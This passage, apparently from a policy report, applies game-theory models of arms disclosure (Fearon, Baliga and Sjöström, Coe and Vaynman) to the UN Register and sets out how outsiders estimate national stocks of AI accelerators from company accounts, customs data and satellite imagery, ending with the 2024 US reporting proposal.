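Good relations were therefore probably necessary to start these exchanges. They do less to explain why the exchanges continued for years after relations worsened. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 but did not suspend the Vienna Document until 2022. In 2015, governments were still taking part in an exchange they would never have negotiated at that point, perhaps because leaving would have meant losing their neighbours' data and drawing attention to their own forces.

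It is much harder to show that the data improved relations or prevented a conflict. The Vienna Document's procedures did not stop the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ended its participation when its neighbours most wanted to know what its forces were doing. The European record supports the narrower claim that states can agree to declare their stocks when tension is low, and that a reciprocal exchange with inspections can then survive even if relations become much worse, though probably not if its members go to war with each other.

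## Formal theory on why states hide their stocks

The European agreements gave each government its rivals' figures, and a way to check them, in return for its own. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why governments might want both before declaring a stock. The models below deal with war, arms control and secret weapons rather than the Register, so applying them to its yearly form takes some inference.

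### Why rivals discount unchecked figures

War is wasteful, so two governments that know each side's chance of winning should be able to agree on something better. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this with two players who must divide $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum, so fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. The same reasoning applies to two states, A and B, dividing whatever is in dispute, with A's share running from 0 to 1. If A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost A and B a and b respectively, both prefer any share for A between p − a and p + b to war.

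States may still fail to reach these settlements because each has private information about its own strength. They could share it, but each also wants a better deal, so a state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions. It may also hide its strength if disclosure would leave it vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that a state may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep to a settlement.

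He then extends his model so that one state can announce how strong it is, or what it would fight for, before another decides how much to take from it. If the second state took less from those that claimed to be strong, every state would make that claim, and the second state would learn nothing from it. A signal is believable only if it carries a burden or risk that a weaker state would be unwilling to accept, as mobilizing troops does.

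Japan had this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan was willing to compromise and might have got better terms if Russia had known how good the Japanese army was. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

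A government runs little risk in reporting a false holdings figure to the Register, since nobody inspects the weapons. Its reputation could suffer if satellites later exposed the falsehood, and Fearon accepts that repeated dealings between states can make their statements more credible. Even so, a hostile neighbour would probably trust its own intelligence more than the reported figure.

### An illustrative example

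This example uses invented numbers. A rival is deciding whether to attack a state that may be weak or strong. It gains 4 by attacking a weak state, loses 6 by attacking a strong one and gets 0 if it does not attack. If p is the chance that the state is strong, the rival can expect an attack to bring:

4 × (1 − p) − 6 × p = 4 − 10p

This is positive only if p is below 0.4, so the rival attacks only if it thinks the state has less than a 40% chance of being strong.

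Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the state is strong. It would lose 2 on average by attacking, so it leaves the state alone. A weak state is safe as long as it stays silent. A strong state is also safe without declaring, so it has no reason to fill in the form if doing so takes any effort.

When its estimate is 0.3, the rival expects to gain 1 from attacking, so it attacks. A strong state now wants to declare its strength. An unchecked declaration does not help, because a weak state would make the same one and the rival's estimate would stay at 0.3. If inspectors can confirm the declaration, the strong state is safe, but the rival will conclude that any state that stays silent is weak. It would have attacked the weak state anyway, but it now expects to gain 4 instead of 1. An added penalty of 2, such as trade sanctions, would have stopped the attack while the rival was unsure,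 but now the penalty would have to be more than 4.

Even at 0.6, declarations by other states can take away a weak state's protection. Suppose there are 100 states that the rival cannot tell apart, and 60 are strong. If 33 strong states prove their strength, 27 of the remaining 67 are strong, which is just over 40 percent, and the rival still does not attack. If a 34th proves its strength, the share drops to 26 of 66, just under 40 percent, and the rival becomes willing to attack any state that stays silent, which gives every strong state a reason to declare.

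Either silence or openness can therefore persist. While few states declare, strong states don't need to, because silence is safe. Once most strong states have proved their strength, staying silent becomes dangerous because it suggests weakness.

### Why voluntary reporting does not force disclosure

Economists call the spread of disclosure from stronger states to weaker ones "unravelling". When there are many levels of strength, the strongest states prove theirs first. Rivals then lower their estimates of how strong the others are, so the strongest of those gain by proving their strength too. This continues until only the weakest stay silent, and rivals know from their silence that they are weak. If the Register worked this way, all but the weakest states would report their holdings with little prompting from the UN.

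But unravelling needs conditions the Register does not provide. States must be able to prove what they declare, and the Register has no inspectors. Rivals must also know that a silent state could have declared, whereas a blank in the Register may only mean that a ministry was short of staff. Declaring must take little money or effort and reveal nothing else useful to an enemy, and a state must always benefit from looking stronger.

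*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström 2008) shows that this last condition can fail even if inspections are perfect and almost free. In the model, a big power faces a small one that can pay to try to develop weapons of mass destruction. The small power then decides whether to admit inspectors, and the big power decides whether to attack. The big power may be a "dove" that doesn't want to attack, a "hawk" that wants to attack in any case, or an "opportunist" that would attack an unarmed state but not one it knows to be armed. The small power is probably an ordinary state, but there is a small chance that it would do something extreme with the weapons, such as share them with terrorists.

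In the model, an unarmed small power refuses inspectors to keep opportunists unsure whether it has weapons. An armed one may also refuse, because the big power could take openly displayed weapons as a sign that the state is dangerous, and attack. Since both may refuse, a refusal does not reveal that a state is unarmed. If the big power preferred to leave even a dangerous state alone once it was armed, an armed state could show its weapons without this fear, and it would become known which states had weapons.

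Baliga and Sjöström find that secrecy can also reduce arming. If a small power's weapons always become known, it has a strong reason to acquire some, since an opportunistic big power will attack it if it has none. If it can keep others uncertain, it can sometimes do without the weapons. When weapons are expensive enough to develop, every kind of big power is better off leaving the small one's arsenal uncertain. When they are cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and at least some opportunists prefer to know whether it has. Uncertainty can also hurt the small power, because an opportunist may attack it in the mistaken belief that it is unarmed.

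This result is harder to apply to the Register's categories, because 20 more tanks rarely decide whether an attack is worthwhile, whereas a few nuclear weapons can. A government with a large army might still worry that publishing the army's size would alarm its neighbours, a concern the worked example leaves out.

*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, models a state with two enemies. One would attack if the state were weak, and the other would strike first if the state were building up its strength. The state may do best to keep both uncertain about its strength, depending on how hawkish they are and how good their intelligence is. A public register gives both enemies the same figure. A closed exchange at least lets the state keep that figure from an enemy that is not a member.

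### The trade-off between verification and exposure

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states often refuse inspections, even though only checkable declarations persuade a rival. In its model, one state may arm in secret, and another may respond by attacking or building up its own arms. They can instead agree that the first will not arm. The first state also decides whether to allow monitoring, which can mean inspections, overhead surveillance or voluntary reports.

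The monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, the condition is:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new arms than if the other side caught and punished it, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left-hand side is the chance that the cheating comes to light, multiplied by the largest reward the cheating state could lose. That chance includes successful attempts, because in the model everyone learns of the new arms at once. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating.

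If monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. They could raise the level of monitoring, τ, as far as necessary, and both would save the cost of an arms race. But inspectors at a base may also learn how to attack it, or how run-down its equipment is. If they learn too much, the monitoring state will do better by using the information than by keeping the deal. No deal is possible when deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow.

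In the worked example, suppose the inspection that proves a state is strong also shows the rival where its aircraft are. If this turns the rival's loss of 6 from attacking into a gain of 1, an inspection meant to deter the rival gives it a reason to attack.

Coe and Vaynman's evidence from Britain between the world wars is directly about stocks. In 1932 the Admiralty thought inspections unnecessary for counting warships, since everyone could see them being built. But it opposed inspections that might reveal Britain's stocks of war material. Some of these stocks had fallen dangerously low, which the Admiralty considered acceptable only because other countries did not know. Ministers worried especially that France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack, might stop believing in that guarantee if it learned of the shortages. A government may therefore want to hide low stocks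 from its friends as much as from its enemies.

The great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without inspections. They reached no agreement on land and air forces, where limits would have needed inspectors. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union eased the trade-off between verification and secrecy for medium-range missiles. The United States dropped its demand for inspections "anytime anywhere" and proposed a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

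The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the trade-off arose in important cases, though it may not have decided all of them. For example, the Soviet leadership accepted inspections partly because it concluded that the military had been hiding incompetence more than secrets. Adversaries still face the trade-off. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, asks how they can prove compliance without becoming more vulnerable to espionage.

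The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to look at. Equipment that resembles civilian goods needs more intrusive checks, while privately owned sites that play no role in security hold fewer military secrets. Both points apply to AI accelerators in commercial data centres, so we cannot tell from the theory alone whether they would be easier or harder to verify than tanks.

### Two readings of Iraq

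Secrecy is a rational choice in both models, but the researchers disagree about why Saddam Hussein resisted inspections when he no longer had weapons of mass destruction. Baliga and Sjöström cite evidence that he refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that he feared what else inspectors would find, and reject the common view that he was bluffing to deter Iran. Inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived, and the office in charge of concealing the weapons programmes also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him.

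The disagreement matters for how any data exchange should be designed. A trusted inspector who reports only the number of weapons might solve the problem if a state is hiding other secrets, but not if it wants to keep the number itself from its rivals. The Admiralty's concern in 1932 was of the second kind. For Iraq, Coe and Vaynman have the better evidence, since Iraq mainly obstructed visits to sites connected with the regime's security, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger such visits posed. American officials nonetheless took Iraq's refusals as a sign that it still had the weapons, which shows that secrecy can harm even a state with nothing illegal to hide.

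### Choosing what to reveal

A government can reveal some capabilities and hide others. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study military capabilities that depend on secrecy, including American methods of tracking Soviet submarines. Revealing such a capability may impress a rival but also lets the rival prepare countermeasures. Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and doubt that the rival can counter it.

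The risk of countermeasures explains secrecy about special systems better than it explains why states leave holdings forms blank. A tank still works when the enemy knows it exists, and knowing that a state has 340 tanks does not let an enemy counter them cheaply. If this risk were the main concern, we would expect governments to publish totals for ordinary equipment and leave out a few details. Missile stocks are a partial exception because they run down in a war.

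In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) adds that a state can show what a weapon does while keeping its technical data secret. He recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns in plain view and looked formidable, while American ships stored better missiles out of sight below deck. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken uses cases such as the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft to describe how governments can choose what to reveal, how and when. A yearly form takes away much of that freedom because its categories and date are fixed, so a government cannot announce its new aircraft and omit its shortage of artillery without leaving a visible gap.

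### Why a transfer gives away less than a stock

If a rival is likely to learn a fact anyway, a state loses little by reporting it. Let V be the value of the secret to the state and q the chance that the rival finds out from someone else. The state's expected loss from reporting is then (1 − q) × V. To use invented values, q might be 0.9 for an import that the supplier may also report, and 0.2 for a stock that no other government has a record of. The state would lose a tenth of V by reporting the import and four-fifths of V by reporting the stock.

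V is also usually smaller for a transfer than for a full count. If the rival thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the state is strong, news of a few more tanks will barely change that estimate, and the rival will still hold off. A full count could move the estimate to nearly 0 or nearly 1, and so change the rival's decision.

Withholding a transfer also carries a risk, because if the supplier reports the sale, others may wonder what else the buyer is leaving out. Withholding holdings doesn't carry this risk, because no other state reports them.

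### The predictions and the record

The models were not built to predict reporting to the UN, but they imply several things that we can compare with the record:

| What the theory implies | What governments have done | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| States report transfers more readily than stocks | For 2018, all 43 reporting states gave transfers and 18 gave holdings | Good, though the UN also requests transfers more firmly |
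| States declare when the figures would not change a rival's decision | Most known declarers are in Europe or allied with the United States | Fair |
| States give least detail where a number would help an enemy most | Japan withheld its missile stocks; Germany did not name its missile types | Good for missiles, poor for ships |
| Rivals exchange stock figures only if they can check them | European rivals exchanged them with inspections | Good, but from one region and period |
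| Openness spreads once enough states declare | States declaring holdings fell from 31 for 2001 to 18 for 2018 | No sign of spreading |

Alliances may explain why some vulnerable states declare their holdings. Lithuania is far weaker than Russia, but Russia's decision to attack it would depend more on NATO's response than on the number of Lithuanian missiles, so publishing the number does Lithuania little harm. India and Pakistan have no comparable guarantee against each other, and neither has declared its holdings. Finland declared before it joined NATO, but Russia could already check some of its data through the European exchanges, which made the figures more believable than an unchecked return.

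France has generally been least open about its ships, the opposite of what the Admiralty's reasoning would suggest. Ships are what outsiders can count most easily, so fear of exposure is a poor explanation for leaving them out.

Under the theory, weak states also have a reason to exaggerate their holdings in unchecked returns. Nobody can tell from the record how often they do, because a false figure could stay in the database for years unnoticed. States that want to hide something seem to prefer leaving it out, as Japan did with its missiles.

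### Silence without a strategy

The models explain much less about why peaceful states do not file reports. Fear of attack cannot explain why a Pacific island state would stop confirming that it had imported no tanks, or why so many governments published their military spending at home but did not send it to the UN.

The worked example accounts for part of this. When no rival is likely to attack, a declaration brings no benefit, so a government will skip it if it takes any effort at all. But the models treat a state as a single decision-maker that weighs each disclosure. In practice, a defence ministry may have the figures while a foreign ministry handles the form, and neither may have considered what a rival would infer from missing figures.

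States that neglect to file can also protect those with something to hide. In the group of 100 states, silence remains safe only if at least 27 of the 60 strong ones stay silent. The rival's calculation is the same whether strong states stay silent on purpose or never got round to filing. If reminders and simpler forms led most of them to make checkable declarations, silence would no longer protect the weak states. But the Register's returns are unchecked, so weak states could file too and claim to be strong.

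## What outsiders can measure of national AI compute

A government reveals little by declaring a stock that its rivals can already estimate. An army's tanks are hard to count from outside, but most AI accelerators come from a few companies that publish their revenue, and many run in data centres large enough to see in satellite images. Researchers have used this information to estimate how many accelerators exist and where they are. Their estimates are fairly good for the world total and for the United States, but have a wide margin of error for China.

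### Company accounts

Many of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing. Because some accelerators are much faster than others, Epoch converts chip counts into "H100-equivalents". It divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

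The estimates start from chip companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales shows Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware for data centres rising from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch uses Nvidia's remarks to investors to split such revenue between chip models, then divides each model's share by its price to estimate how many chips were sold. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how it also compares the memory and wafers needed for that many chips with estimates of supply.

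Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* later used Epoch's figures to calculate a total of around 20 million for chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Epoch's database covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it misses chips from other Chinese designers.

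Dividing the total among owners takes more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for ownership relies on Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that half among companies using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the results for Microsoft and Meta against their reported equipment spending.

The estimates are best for companies that disclose a lot. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. During 2025 it reported only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch used the 2024 figures to calculate how much power each older chip needed, and Nvidia's server specifications to estimate the same for newer chips. It concluded that CoreWeave had about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, including some not yet installed, with a 90 percent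 range of 507,000 to 534,000.

That range is less than 3 percent either way, but it depends on Epoch's assumption that CoreWeave buys the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. Epoch also checked its estimate against CoreWeave's revenue. Renting out that many chips at typical prices would have brought in about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

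Sales figures do not show exactly what is in use. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers a chip, often to a company that assembles servers, and the final customer may not receive and install it until weeks or months later. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, which Epoch leaves out of the ownership figures.

### Customs records

When a chip crosses a border, customs offices on both sides should record it, much as two governments should both report an arms transfer to the Register. But according to World Trade Atlas, a site that charts trade data, the relevant customs codes cover all processors, memory and computer assemblies, so they cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs.

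Many chips also pass through a third country. Hong Kong led the world in processor imports in 2023, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, largely because it is a hub for re-exports. An estimate of Hong Kong's stock that counted imports without subtracting exports would include a huge number of chips that had already left.

Epoch AI has combined customs records with data on domestic production to estimate where accelerators end up. *Geopolitics of AI* gives its newest national shares, dated October 2026. It estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself.

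Comparing importers' and exporters' trade records can reveal shipments that one country did not record. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap does not prove chip smuggling, because importers often record where goods were made instead of where they were shipped from, and the servers may not contain accelerators.

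The check works better for chips than for tanks in one respect, because customs offices routinely record commercial trade for tax purposes, while two governments can agree to leave an arms sale out of their UN reports. In the Malaysian case, the buyer's customs office supplied the larger figure.

### Satellite images, permits and power

Large data centres produce so much heat that they need cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database lists three features that distinguish them from warehouses in these images: rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch finds likely sites through news reports, company announcements and searches of satellite images, and looks for permits that local authorities have published. In the United States, permits for diesel generators often state how much backup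 power a company plans to install.

The next step is to estimate how much electricity the computers use. A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, Epoch's model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit. Since nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, Epoch can work back from cooling to computing power:

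IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that servers and other computing equipment use. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch reckons that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 megawatts, the site's real capacity is probably between 71 and 140 megawatts.

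Mistakes can be much larger. Epoch first estimated the power capacity of a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for its size, because it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of accelerators.

Estimating compute from power adds another uncertainty, because satellite images don't show which chips are inside. Epoch AI usually infers the chip model from what the owner is likely to have bought. Its *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, assuming it uses Huawei's Ascend chips. At a data centre in Abilene, Texas, which uses Nvidia chips, Epoch counts 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, the Huawei site would have about 147,000, some 80 percent more.

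Satellite images are better at showing when a site grows. At Horinger, Epoch dated the start of land clearing to October 2023 and judged that the first building was running by June 2025, partly because the images suggested its fans were turning. It estimated that the site's compute doubled to 41,000 H100-equivalents by May 2026 and nearly doubled again by August, steps that a yearly declaration would not have shown.

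By November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 data centres, mostly American, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. It estimated that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78 percent. Two months earlier, the estimate had been 44 percent for 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. Coverage hardly rose with the 13 added sites, probably because companies were installing new chips almost as fast as Epoch could find them.

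Governments and paying customers may know more than these public estimates show. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a satellite-based model that it does not publish. Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications or recruit informants, which would help most with what satellite images cannot show.

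### National totals by location and by owner

A country's compute stock can mean the accelerators on its territory or those its companies own. The two counts give different totals:

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location, 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Pilz and colleagues |
| Compute that has ended up in the country since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
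| Compute owned by the country's companies, end of 2025, without smuggled chips | At least 71% | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |

The first row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for which Pilz and colleagues compiled a database of large systems. It is a dated snapshot, and it adds up only the individual systems the researchers could identify. The newer estimate in the second row follows chips of all kinds through trade and production. Because the methods differ, China's lower share in the second row doesn't mean that its share has fallen by a third since the first study.

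Later figures from the same line of research are closer to the newer estimate. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used Epoch's database of 786 computing clusters and found 77.6 percent of performance in the United States and 10.8 percent in China, but only 482 of the clusters had a confirmed location and performance. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also uses Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public.

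For the United States, the ownership figure in the table covers only five companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Adding Epoch's estimates for CoreWeave and xAI brings it to about 77 percent, compared with 72 percent when measured by location. American companies run data centres abroad, which would explain why the ownership figure is higher. But the two estimates cover different periods, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than five points.

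China's share, by contrast, is lower by ownership than by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's compute, half the share located in China. Most of the difference probably comes from smuggled chips, which the ownership figure leaves out, rather than from foreign companies' data centres in China. Adding Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips raises the Chinese share to between 8 and 9 percent.

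Neither count includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch says American rules generally allow such rentals, subject to limits on use and checks against sanctions lists. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, in which companies check who their buyers are, to enforce its existing policies and learn how others get round them.

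Suppose an American company puts 100,000 accelerators in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer. The chips could be attributed to Malaysia by location, the United States by ownership or China by use. If Malaysia declared by location and the United States by ownership, both would count them, and if they swapped methods, neither would. Governments exchanging declarations would first have to agree on one method, as they did in the CFE treaty, which counted American tanks in Europe but not those in the United States.

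### What two declarations would expose

Suppose a country declares 1.0 million accelerators one year and 1.5 million the next. Its trading partners report sending it 0.4 million, it exports none and it retires 0.05 million. The bookkeeping that links a stock to its flows then gives:

0.5 − 0.4 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.15 million accelerators

The country must have made the missing 150,000 chips itself, imported them without any partner recording the trade, or done both. The declarations do not show which. A government that says it makes no accelerators in effect admits to the unrecorded imports. If those imports broke a rival's export ban, the government may prefer to claim that its own factories made the chips.

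Outsiders can test that claim. If they know from the supply of memory chips that domestic factories could have made at most 100,000 accelerators, at least 50,000 must have come from abroad. But the number of unexplained chips is only as accurate as the figures used to calculate it. If recorded imports could be wrong by 10 percent and retirements could be anywhere from zero to 100,000, the number of unexplained chips could be anywhere from 60,000 to 240,000.

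Without declarations, the calculation is nearly useless. If outsiders can estimate each year's stock only to within 20 percent, the first total could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 million chips and the second from 1.2 to 1.8 million, so the stock might have grown by a million chips or not at all. The error in the growth would be smaller if both estimates were wrong by the same proportion, but an outsider could not be sure of that. An honest declaration is therefore valuable even when it confirms outsiders' rough estimates.

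The same arithmetic works for a single company. According to Bloomberg reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia accounted for only about 86,000 at the company's sites, leaving about 50,000 unexplained. They may have gone to China, but this remains an allegation, and it came to light only because someone had counted the chips on site as well as those shipped.

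### China's own output and smuggled chips

The unexplained part matters most for China, because it both makes accelerators and receives them in breach of American export controls. Epoch estimates the number of smuggled chips by combining evidence on chips leaving legal supply chains with evidence on the size of the resale market in China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

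Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, although many of the allegations are unproven. The rest depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch thinks investigators and journalists may have found anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of all smuggling, and has little evidence to narrow that range.

Other estimates are similar but lower. ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS model, so the agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

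Outsiders can estimate an upper limit for a country's domestic chip production more easily than they can count it. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Legal Nvidia chips made up about 400,000 of that, which leaves roughly 800,000 from Huawei and, in smaller numbers, the American company AMD. This remainder comes from subtracting one rough estimate from another, so Huawei's real total could be well above or below it.

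Huawei cannot quickly catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that China makes in small quantities. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, likewise argues that three million imported H200 chips would give China more compute than it could make itself until at least 2028.

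If China declared its full stock, outsiders could subtract legal imports and likely domestic output to estimate the number of smuggled chips. A declared total of 2.0 million would imply about 800,000 smuggled chips, and a total of 1.4 million would imply about 200,000. Either figure would greatly narrow Epoch's range. American officials would also learn how well their export controls were working, which gives China a reason to stay silent even if it doesn't mind others knowing how much compute it has. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so embarrassment at home is unlikely to be what keeps it from declaring them.

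### How accelerators differ from weapons

A defence ministry can count its tanks from its own inventory, but private companies own most AI accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government might not know its national total today and would have to collect figures from the owners before declaring one. Joint ownership complicates the count further. Epoch attributes Colossus 2, a large data centre in Memphis, to xAI for simplicity, although outside investors own part of it.

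Those companies also publish far more than armies do, because investors expect it. Purchases from Nvidia and rentals of its chips both leave traces in companies' published accounts. Outsiders can estimate compute stocks mainly because of these disclosures, but the method works less well for Chinese companies, which Epoch groups into a single category.

Most accelerators do civilian work, and the same chip can serve very different purposes. Google and Meta use theirs to choose which posts and advertisements people see and to develop new AI models, and Google also rents some out. Epoch says it is "quite unclear" how cloud rental, AI research and companies' own products rank as uses of accelerators. Two countries with a million accelerators each could therefore have very different AI programmes, or could differ more widely still, with one using its chips for its military and the other for shopping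 recommendations.

Because compute can be rented remotely, its users may neither own the chips nor be in the same country as them. Unlike a tank crew, a developer can use hardware in another country, training a model there and stopping the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent nearly all the compute they use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available for anyone to rent. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes separate estimates of who uses compute, which Epoch began publishing in September 2026. They cover five leading developers, not countries.

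Accelerators also age much faster than weapons. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, finds that earlier generations were used to train the most advanced AI models for roughly four years, whereas armies still count tanks from the 1960s. Declaring only the number of accelerators, without specifying which accelerator models they are, would therefore mislead even more than declaring only the number of tanks.

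Fast growth makes a country's stock of compute harder to hide. Transfer reports leave out the tanks a country already had, but few countries had many modern accelerators before 2022. Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. If a country's purchases tripled every year, the latest two years would account for eight-ninths of everything it had ever bought. For a country that imports all its accelerators, a few years of transfer reports would reveal most of its stock.

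### What only a declaration would reveal

A declared national total would add little for the United States, because outsiders can already estimate it from company accounts and check much of it against satellite images. They know much less about who uses the chips, because the contracts for a particular data centre are often secret. Epoch also has no comprehensive breakdown of who owns roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute. An intelligence agency or an army could buy several thousand accelerators without visibly changing the estimates.

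In China, outsiders can be unsure who owns the chips even at a large site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100-equivalents, but says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Smaller data centres are harder to find. Epoch thinks that sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share of the world's compute, and a search for large cooling systems would miss most of them. A state could include these sites in a declared total without revealing their locations.

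China publishes figures of its own. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports a target of 300 exaflops of national computing capacity for 2025, and 633 large data centres in 2023. The target counts 32-bit operations, which have no fixed ratio to the 8-bit operations in Epoch's estimates. The target shows that China is willing to advertise the scale of its computing, but it gives outsiders almost no help in working out how many accelerators the country has.

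For a country such as Malaysia, which hosts large data centres for foreign customers, the most useful declaration would list chips by location and name their owners. Customs records show what arrived, and satellite images show some of the buildings, but only a count on site could confirm that the chips are still there.

If an agreement required every country to declare its national total, some would therefore disclose more new information than others. The United States would mostly confirm what its companies had already told investors. China would disclose the combined size of its domestic output and smuggled imports, which outsiders have been unable to estimate to within a million H100-equivalents. Under the Register, importers complain that they reveal more than countries that make their own weapons. A declaration of AI accelerator stocks would reverse that, since the United States, the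 largest producer of chip designs, would have the least left to reveal.

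## Rules and proposals for declaring AI compute stocks

No international agreement requires a government to declare how many AI accelerators its country has. The closest precedents are domestic rules that require companies to report to their own authorities. An international exchange would probably depend on such rules, because private companies own most accelerators and a government would need their figures to declare a total.

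### The American proposal of 2024

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed that companies notify it every quarter about large computing clusters and large AI training runs (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, Federal Register, 2024). BIS was carrying out an executive order of October 2023, under which anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster would have to report its location and total computing power.

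The proposal covered clusters whose machines were connected by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second and could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second when training AI. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold is roughly 100,000 H100s, or 50,000 if a company counted the faster 8-bit operations. BIS did not specify which type of operation to count. It estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year.

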